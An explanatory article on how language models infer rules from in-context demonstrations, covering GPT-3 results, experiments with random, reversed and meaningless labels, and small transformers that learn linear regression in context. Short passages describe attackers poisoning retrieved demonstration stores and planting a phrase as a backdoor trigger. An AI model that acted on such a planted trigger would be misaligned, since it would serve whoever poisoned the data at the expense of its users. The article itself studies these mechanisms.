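# How language models infer task rules from examples in a prompt, and how attackers exploit this

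## What it means to learn a rule from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies at the time of use. For example, a prompt might contain three English words, each with its French translation, followed by a fourth English word alone. A capable model will continue with the French for the fourth word, even if the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each worked pair is a *demonstration*, and the new input that the model must answer is the *query*.

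### How a language model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In basic training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in existing text, with no separate objective for examples, labels or tasks.

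Most such models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer in a typical language model has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. The other is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted average of the information there, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Heads cannot use later positions, so each prediction depends only on the text so far. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

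The attention heads matter most for what follows. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. It might still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little more. Restoring the feed-forward networks would not help, since they process each position separately. Demonstrations come earlier in the text than the query, so without attention no information from them could reach the position where the model predicts the answer.

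### GPT-3 and the symbols between the letters

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and 96 layers that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Current models far surpass GPT-3, but researchers still use the paper's terms: "zero-shot" for a prompt with an instruction and no demonstrations, "one-shot" for one demonstration, and "few-shot" for several, typically 10 to 100.

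"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether GPT-3 could restore 10,000 common English words with a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. For example, "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". With the same weights throughout, GPT-3 restored 8.26% of the words with no demonstrations in the prompt, 45.4% with one, and 67.2% with 100.

Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model really does learn such tasks at the time of use. It could barely do them unprompted, and strings like these are unlikely to turn up often in training text, though they could not rule that out. A sister task limits the claim. Asked to restore words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 1% even after 100 demonstrations. Reversal is about as simple a rule as one could write down, so the simplicity of a rule on paper is a poor guide to whether a network can pick it up. (The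 tokens may be part of the trouble, since the model receives chunks of words and not letters.)

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether demonstrations teach a model a new task or only help it identify one it met in training. The paper suggests that the answer varies by task, along a spectrum. Removing stray symbols from words is probably near the "new" end. Translation must be learned mostly in training, because a few dozen word pairs are too few to teach French vocabulary. Demonstrations can also simply show the format of the answer. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, they mainly showed GPT-3 that the answer should be exactly one word long. GPT-3 needed several demonstrations to recognize this, and it did worse with one than with none.

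### The task in symbols

Write the demonstrations as D = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each x is an input and each y its output. Let x without a subscript be the query. Out of a set of candidate answers, the model outputs the one with the highest probability given everything in the prompt:

ŷ = arg max p(y | D, x)

"Arg max" means the value of y that makes the expression after it largest. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the task this way and lets D include an optional instruction. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still uses essentially the same formula.

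In the simplest case, the probability of each answer comes directly from next-token prediction. If the labels are 0 and 1, and the network gives "1" a probability of 0.62 after the query and "0" a probability of 0.31, the output is 1. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. For this reason, Brown and colleagues compared likelihood per token in most of their multiple-choice tests.

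When D is fixed and only the query varies, the network behaves as a function from inputs to outputs, and a different D gives a different function with the same weights. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, therefore treat in-context learning as an ordinary learning algorithm that takes a dataset and produces a classifier. On this reading, a model infers a rule if it gives the outputs the rule would give on new inputs. Behaviour alone cannot show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the rule.

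The model receives D as text in a particular order, although the formula makes it look like an unordered set. In one measurement on GPT-3, accuracy on a standard sentiment test ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending only on the order of the demonstrations.

### Fine-tuning and written reasoning

The older way to adapt a language model is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by continuing training on examples of the desired task. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The change persists across all later prompts. What a model picks up in context lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the prompt; *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as "ephemeral and memoryless". An attacker needs access to the weights or the training data to tamper with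 a model by fine-tuning, but only has to get text into the prompt to tamper with the demonstrations.

Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which added written reasoning to the demonstrations in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. An ordinary demonstration gives only the question and the answer, 11. The paper's version includes the working before the answer: two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. After seeing such demonstrations, a large enough model wrote out similar working for the next problem and got more problems right.

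The written steps help because they become part of the text, so attention heads can use "six" when the network computes the next token. Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues support this. In the first, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the second, it wrote the steps after the answer. The model did not do much better in either experiment than it did with ordinary demonstrations.

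Wei and colleagues used demonstrations to elicit chain of thought, so it is not an alternative to in-context learning. It contrasts with *implicit inference*, in which the model infers and applies a rule inside the network without writing any reasoning before the answer. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for reasoning in general. In explicit reasoning, the model generates textual steps and then an answer that depends on them, while in implicit reasoning the intermediate steps are internal states and only the answer appears. An observer can read a written chain and check it for errors, but to study internal states, researchers have to probe the network or reason backwards from its outputs.

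When a model answers in one token without written reasoning, it has to work out the rule and apply it in a single pass through its layers. Models can do a fair amount in that pass. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested frontier models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions. GPT-5.5 reached a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and the task length at which the best models reach that rate has doubled roughly every year for six years.

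### Three reviews, three rules

Suppose a prompt contains these three film reviews, with labels and no instruction.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast, and the ending stayed with me for days. | 1 |
| I loved this film from the first scene to the last, and so did everyone I took along. | 1 |
| Dull and far too loud. | 0 |

Most people will take 1 to mean that the reviewer liked the film. That rule fits. So does the rule that 1 marks a review of more than ten words, and so does the rule that 1 marks a review containing the word "film". (A rule about commas would work too.) On the demonstrations these rules are indistinguishable. They part company on new inputs:

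| Query | Sentiment rule | Length rule | "Film" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loved every minute. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The plot drags for two hours and then stops without resolving anything at all. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A terrible film. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The demonstrations fit the rules in all three columns, and more of the same kind would not narrow them down. A hundred long, favourable reviews with "film" in them and a hundred short, hostile ones without it would still fit all three. Narrowing them down takes a demonstration on which the rules disagree. If "Loved every minute." appeared in the prompt with the label 1, it would rule out both the length rule and the "film" rule.

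For a learner that assigns probabilities to rules, Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line. Let S be the sentiment rule and L the length rule:

P(S | D) / P(L | D) = [P(D | S) / P(D | L)] × [P(S) / P(L)]

Both rules predict every label in D equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. A learner that was nine times as confident in S as in L before reading the demonstrations is still nine times as confident afterward.

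The problem does not depend on my having picked awkward reviews.

The difficulty is quite general. If only ten reviews could ever be written and the prompt labels three of them, the other seven can be labeled 0 or 1 in 2⁷ = 128 ways, each of which is a rule that fits the demonstrations perfectly. For any one of the seven, 64 of those rules give the label 1 and 64 give 0, so something other than the demonstrations has to determine which label to choose.

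A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples. The term is neutral, since a learner without such a bias would have no basis for answering a new query. The idea is much older than language models. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* illustrates it with a program that must learn which blocks are stable on a table. The program can perceive size, colour and shape, but only shape affects stability. A designer who knows this can restrict the program to rules about shape. Nobody specifies a language model's preferences in this way. They come from training on enormous amounts of text, and the model's developers mostly discover them afterwards, by testing.

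Si and colleagues ran such tests with prompts much like the one above, and the GPT-3 models generally followed sentiment rather than length or single words. They also point out that when a prompt relies on a handful of examples, either the model's bias has to match the intended task or something else in the prompt has to supply the missing information, such as an instruction or the labels "positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0.

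The remaining questions are how a network infers one rule from a few labelled examples, what inside it carries that rule to the query, and who can influence which rule it infers. Often a program, rather than the person asking, chooses the demonstrations. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* examines retrieval systems in which software scores every example in a stored dataset against the query, usually by similarity, and puts the top few into the prompt. Anyone who can write to that dataset can therefore influence which examples appear in D, and they don't need to falsify any labels to exploit this. In the three reviews, every label is correct, yet the word "film" always goes with the label 1. An attacker can plant a phrase in the same way, as a trigger for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the phrase is present.

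## Random and reversed labels as a test of whether models learn the rule

If the three film reviews had been labeled "positive" and "negative" instead of 1 and 0, a model could label a new review correctly without learning anything from the pairs. It would only need to recognize that the prompt contains film reviews and words for sentiment, and apply what it learned about both in training. To test whether models use the pairs, researchers corrupt the labels in the demonstrations without changing the input texts, and measure how much accuracy falls.

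### What corrupted labels should do to accuracy

Two hypothetical models each label 100 new reviews, 50 favourable and 50 hostile, and each can tell the two kinds apart 90% of the time. One model ignores the labels in the demonstrations and always uses "positive" and "negative" in their ordinary sense. The other uses the words in whatever sense the demonstrations give them. An experimenter scores both models against the true labels.

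| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that ignores them | Model that follows them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% on average |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% |

Under reversed labels, the follower calls a review "negative" whenever it judges the review to be favourable, so its 90 correct judgements become 90 wrong answers. Under random labels, it averages 50% because every set of labels is as likely as the opposite set, which would make the follower give the opposite answer to every query. It therefore answers each query correctly under exactly one of the two sets.

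Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. Let a be a model's accuracy with correct labels, and suppose it follows the labels on a fraction w of the queries and ignores them on the rest. Then:

accuracy with random labels = a − w(a − ½)

accuracy with reversed labels = a − w(2a − 1)

Reversing the labels therefore lowers accuracy by exactly twice as much as randomizing them. With a = 0.9 and w = 0.25, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under random labels and to 70% under reversed ones.

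Random labels are also a weak test because the right and wrong ones can cancel out. Suppose eight of 16 labels are right and eight are wrong. A learner that weighs the evidence finds equal support for the labels' ordinary and reversed meanings, so it falls back on its prior belief and answers as if it had ignored the labels. The same learner might well follow 16 reversed labels, since they all point the same way. A small drop in accuracy under random labels therefore does not show that a model cannot learn from labels.

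### The random-label experiment

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, ranging in size from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as detecting sentiment or hate speech and 10 for multiple-choice tasks, but ran the two largest models on only six datasets to save money. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. In the random condition, they kept each input but replaced its label with one drawn at random from the task's set of labels.

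They scored each model in two ways and counted it once for each method, giving a total of 12 models. The "direct" method compares the probability of each label given the input, while the "channel" method compares the probability of the input given each label.

Random labels in the demonstrations lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, models usually did better than with no demonstrations. With all-wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement it got from correctly labeled demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification, its score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score with no demonstrations.

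Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring. When Min and colleagues gave the model only inputs or only labels, it performed little or no better than it did without demonstrations.

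Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly help the model identify a task it already knows. The demonstrations show what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed and how to format them, while the link between input and label comes from the model's training. They argued that if learning means picking up that link from the prompt, these models do not learn new tasks at the time of use, and in-context learning may therefore fail on any task whose link the model has not already acquired. This claim is much stronger than the random-label result can support, and later experiments tested it directly.

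### What the averages hide

Min and colleagues noted one case in which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, on a set of financial news sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a far larger effect with the same model. On a hate-speech dataset, its accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

To measure the effect across tasks, Yoo and colleagues varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy y:

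y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is called the "sensitivity", and it is zero for a model that ignores the labels. Averaged over 17 classification datasets, it was as high as 0.309, which means accuracy rose by about 0.3 points for each percentage point increase in correct labels. On a two-class task, random labels reduce the share of correct labels from 100% to about 50%, so a slope of 0.309 implies that accuracy falls by roughly 15 points. The slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

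They also asked how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If accuracy is 60% with no demonstrations, 75% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, correct labels account for 5 of the 20 points gained, or a quarter.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. The channel method makes models less sensitive to labels, and Yoo and colleagues got their larger effects with direct scoring. Their more telling point is that the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones that the models could hardly do even with correct labels. A model that is guessing cannot lose accuracy when the labels are wrong, so including such datasets in an average makes labels look unimportant.

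When most examples in a dataset belong to one class, corrupting the labels also changes how often each label appears in the prompt, and this alone can shift a model's answers. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on such datasets, the average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. They used 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class tasks and raised the share of reversed labels from 0 to 100%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which, by the formula above, is the score of a model that follows the demonstrated labels on about 84% of queries. Smaller models hardly changed their answers and often stayed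 above 50% even when every label was reversed. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, dropped to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it.

The paper attributes the difference to size. However, OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and had trained it differently from the original GPT-3, so the two models differ in more than size. The same trend appeared in Google's PaLM models, which allow a cleaner comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data.

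Large models followed reversed labels less readily than ordinary ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse on a task when its labels were reversed. The comparison used the largest number of demonstrations tested for each model and task.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. A model can't have learned in training which class "foo" stands for, so it has to infer that from the example pairs. Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at about chance, while the largest scored well above it. Models almost always did better with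 meaningless labels than with reversed ones, as expected, since "foo" has no ordinary meaning to override.

Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, had a mixed effect. It raised the smallest PaLM model's score on meaningless labels by 9.6 points. With fully reversed labels, however, no instruction-tuned PaLM model scored below chance, while the untuned ones scored as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes models better at using the demonstrated pairs, but increases their reliance on the words' ordinary meanings even more.

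### Recognizing a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that these experiments measure two abilities. *Task recognition* is identifying a known task from the inputs and labels in the prompt, and then applying what training has taught the model about it. *Task learning* is acquiring a new mapping from inputs to labels out of the pairs. Formally, a model that uses only task recognition satisfies

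p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left, the model has the demonstrations as input-label pairs, while on the right it has the inputs and labels as separate collections, with no information about which label belongs to which input. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the inputs changes nothing.

| Labels in the demonstrations | What they leave the model to work with |
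|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning, which agree |
| Random | Recognition only, as there is no consistent mapping to learn |
| Meaningless | Mainly learning, as the label words give no clue to the task |
| Reversed | Recognition and learning, which conflict |

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 datasets, using three families of models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. For the meaningless condition, they removed all wording that described the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They also randomly changed which label stood for which class in each prompt, because trained models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

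With random labels, accuracy barely rose with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, given eight demonstrations, already scored about 10 points above the random baseline. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved steadily as they were given more. With only 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well as they did with correct labels. The gain was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

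Model size explains much of the disagreement between the earlier papers. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size mostly recognize tasks they already know. The strong version of their conclusion, that models cannot learn a new mapping from a prompt, is false for large models.

The term "task learning" can still overstate what the model does. To label reviews "foo" and "bar", a model that can already classify sentiment only has to infer which word goes with which class. There are two possible pairings, so the demonstrations have to supply only one bit of information. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might do this by mapping the pattern back to a concept from training, which would make task learning an advanced kind of task recognition.

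One experiment by Jerry Wei and colleagues is harder to explain that way. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers passed a threshold. The prompt gave neither the weights nor the threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

### Label-following in newer models

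Researchers have since repeated these tests on newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026) tested how well three current language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B, predicted properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 labelled examples. The study ran the same tests on two "typed decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted label. The researchers reversed the labels on three two-class tasks and rotated them on two three-class tasks.

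Wrong labels did more harm than having no examples in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task, including all 15 that involved the language models. Wrong labels lowered scores by an average of 0.432 on a scale from 0 to 1, while leaving out the examples lowered them by 0.223. Min and colleagues had found the opposite, that examples with wrong labels were better than no examples. The largest drop was 0.693, for GPT-6.1 Sol on predicting which peptides assemble themselves into larger structures. Scores also fell sharply on a dataset that appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models were probably not recalling its contents from training.

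This setting makes label-following more likely, though. A language model is likely to have much weaker expectations about peptides than about the word "positive", and hundreds of examples provide stronger evidence than 16. The models also returned a short summary of their reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate implicit inference. The results show that current models rely on the pairs when given many, but not that they would as readily label a glowing film review "negative".

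The evidence from smaller open models is less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reversed the labels for eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot learn the reversed meaning. His main statistic, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, does not support this conclusion, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

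With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on a standard sentiment test when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were reversed. It may have followed the reversed labels on about half the queries, or the conflict may have reduced it to guessing. Its prompt also included an instruction to classify sentiment, which contradicted the reversed labels. On the sentiment tasks, one reversed demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy might have kept falling with more demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise found that getting a model to relabel sentiment takes many more demonstrations than changing its persona.

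Other results suggest that size alone does not determine whether a model follows the labels in its prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion weights, some of them not transformers, learned flipped labels on tasks where the relevant knowledge was in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights that could classify sentences using arbitrary labels. Size did matter in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text. Demonstrations helped a 32-billion-weight model mainly on examples that contradicted its training, where the gain was 15.1 points. Shuffling the labels barely affected models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

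A finished model's response to reversed labels may also depend on when its training stopped. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave reversed labels to snapshots of the open model OLMo3 saved during its training. The models switched abruptly back and forth between the ordinary meaning of the labels and the demonstrated one, although their accuracy with correct labels stayed steady. On film reviews, small versions consistently kept to the ordinary meaning, while large ones often followed the demonstrations. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already found that task recognition and task learning compete during training.

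Labels can also change a model's answers when they don't show which answer goes with which input. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) showed six models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) eight demonstrations of a task with the answers "dog" and "cat". The models got 51% to 86% of the dog queries right when the labels were balanced, but 12% or less when all eight labels were "cat". When Liu drew the labels from five nonsense words instead, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

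This fits Min and colleagues' finding that a model learns from demonstrations which answers are allowed, but it also shows how much control that gives whoever chooses the labels. The position of a label mattered too. One correcting demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed just before the query, but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

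## Small transformers trained to do linear regression from a prompt

When a language model answers correctly, it is hard to tell how much the demonstrations contributed and how much training did, because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, without any text. They choose the rule behind each prompt, so they know the right answer to every query. For some tasks, they can also calculate the best possible prediction from the demonstrations and compare the network's predictions with it.

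The usual task is linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them:

y = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

The numbers in w are the hidden rule. They are coefficients, and have nothing to do with the weights of the network.

### Matching the best possible predictor

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on inputs of 20 numbers. For each training prompt, they drew new coefficients and inputs at random from a bell curve centred on zero, calculated the outputs, and trained the network to predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. Training covered 32 million sets of coefficients.

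They compared the network with least squares, which picks the coefficients with the lowest total squared error on the demonstrations. The prompts contained no noise and the rule had 20 coefficients, so least squares could find it exactly from 20 demonstrations. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Cruder methods, such as averaging the outputs of the demonstrations closest to the query, did far worse.

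Memorizing coefficients from training cannot explain the network's accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest match among the 32 million sets of coefficients used in training would leave an error of about 0.2. When they trained a network on only 10,000 sets, the closest match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet that network did about as well as the first.

With fewer than 20 demonstrations, infinitely many linear rules fit, just as several rules fit the three film reviews. The network's answers were then close to those of the fitting rule with the smallest coefficients, which ignores every direction that the demonstrations don't cover. This rule's answer is the best guess when the coefficients come from a bell curve centred on zero. The experimenters chose that distribution, so the origin of the inductive bias is clear here.

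### Gradient descent in one attention layer

Garg and colleagues' results don't show how the network finds the rule. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that the network runs gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. Gradient descent starts with a guess at the coefficients, calculates how the error changes with each one, and adjusts them slightly to reduce the error.

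For a guess w, half the total squared error on the demonstrations is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

A step of size η replaces w with w − η∇L(w). If the first guess is w = 0, each bracket equals −yᵢ, so the coefficients after one step are

w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the query x_q is

ŷ = w₁·x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

The last expression no longer contains any coefficients. It is a sum of the demonstrations' outputs, each weighted by how well its input aligns with the query.

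An attention head can compute a sum of this kind. It multiplies the vector at each position by fixed matrices to get a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and multiplies the vector at the current position by another fixed matrix to get a query q. The dot product kᵢ·q is the score for position i. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention, a simplified version, uses the scores themselves as weights, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If each position holds a whole pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the matrices are chosen so that kᵢ = xᵢ, q = x_q and vᵢ = ηyᵢ, then the output for any prompt is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), which equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

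Take two demonstrations, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and let η = 0.1. The first step gives

w₁ = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0

For the query 3, the prediction is 3.0. The attention layer reaches the same number without computing w₁. Its scores are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, and its values are 0.2 and 0.4, so its output is 0.2×3 + 0.4×6 = 3.0. Such a layer follows the demonstrated outputs completely, so if both outputs change sign, the prediction becomes −3.0.

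In the second step, the errors at w = 1.0 are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 4 = −2. The gradient is (−1)×1 + (−2)×2 = −5, so the coefficient rises by 0.5 to 1.5, and the prediction rises to 4.5. Each further step halves the prediction's distance from the correct answer, 6.

A second attention layer can carry out the second step because the first layer also updates the demonstrations. It subtracts from each output the part that w₁ already explains, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and gets 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the total to 4.5. (In the original construction the prediction builds up with a minus sign, and the output stage reverses it.)

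The step size matters a great deal. With η = 0.2, one step would reach the right answer in this example, while with any η above 0.4 the predictions would move further away at every step. A network has to use one step size for all prompts, so the best it can do is choose a value that works well on average. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training does this. (They divide the error by the number of demonstrations, so η = 0.1 here corresponds to 0.2 in their notation.)

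### What training actually finds

Constructing weights by hand shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts, starting from random weights. Its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent, even on inputs larger than those in training, where both did badly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the hand-constructed ones. This is unusually direct evidence, although a single layer of this kind can do little else. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites a proof that one gradient step gives such a layer the lowest possible training loss when the inputs follow a bell curve.

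The match with gradient descent becomes less exact as the network becomes more like a real transformer. Networks with several linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues had to adjust the inputs at each step to reproduce the networks' behaviour. A single softmax head could not match one gradient step, but two heads came closer because one partly cancelled the distortion softmax introduced in the other.

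Von Oswald and colleagues also gave inputs and outputs separate positions, as in ordinary text. In a two-layer network, the first layer then appeared to copy each output to the position of its input, and the whole network matched one gradient step instead of two. Another difficulty is that a language model processes early demonstrations in its prompt without access to later ones. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, the construction then becomes a version of gradient descent that handles examples one at a time, with a step size that never shrinks, and it may not converge to the best answer.

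Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers use something faster. The best coefficient in the example above is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/5, so the hard part is finding 1/5. (With longer inputs, it is finding the inverse of a matrix.) The iterative form of Newton's method improves an estimate m of 1/5 by replacing it with 2m − 5m². If m starts at 0.1, the predictions for the query 3 compare with those of gradient descent as follows:

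| Prediction | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| Second | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| Third | 5.250 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error with each step, while Newton's method squares it. Fu and colleagues read out a prediction after each layer of a trained transformer with softmax attention. They found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformer also handled inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, which slow gradient descent badly.

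The two accounts are closer than they look, since Fu and colleagues note later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. Still, the table shows that final answers are weak evidence of the procedure that produced them. Two methods can agree on the first two predictions and differ on the third, and researchers had to examine the intermediate layers to distinguish the methods even on this toy task.

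### Recalling known tasks and solving new ones

Garg and colleagues' network was trained on millions of rules. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) investigated how many it needs. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M rules, with eight coefficients each and some noise in the outputs, and compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The first averages the M training rules, giving most weight to those that fit the demonstrations best. It is the best predictor when the rule behind a prompt is one of those M rules. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero to allow for noise. It is the best predictor when the rule could be any set of coefficients from the bell curve.

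An example with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose training included only the rules y = 2x and y = 5x, and a prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow y = 3x. The total squared error is 5 for the first rule and 20 for the second. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, the recalling predictor puts almost all its weight on y = 2x and predicts 6 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 15/5.25 ≈ 2.86 and predicts 8.57, much closer to the true value of 9.

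With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the recalling predictor, doing as well as possible on rules from training and poorly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768), more training on the same rules made a transformer rely more on recall, but above it, more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of coefficients only roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible rules grows much faster.

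This is a clear example of the distinction between task recognition and task learning that Pan and colleagues drew for language models. The same architecture, trained on the same objective, can do either, depending on how varied its training tasks are. Training on more data without making the tasks more varied can make a network worse at new tasks.

It is odd, though, that a network should solve new tasks at all. Training rewards it only for predicting outputs under the M rules, and the recalling predictor is the best possible at that. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the result as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A predictor that recalls has to store every training rule, whereas one general procedure is simpler. They treat training as a contest between the two, in which the logarithm of the odds in favour of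 recall is

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − C(D)

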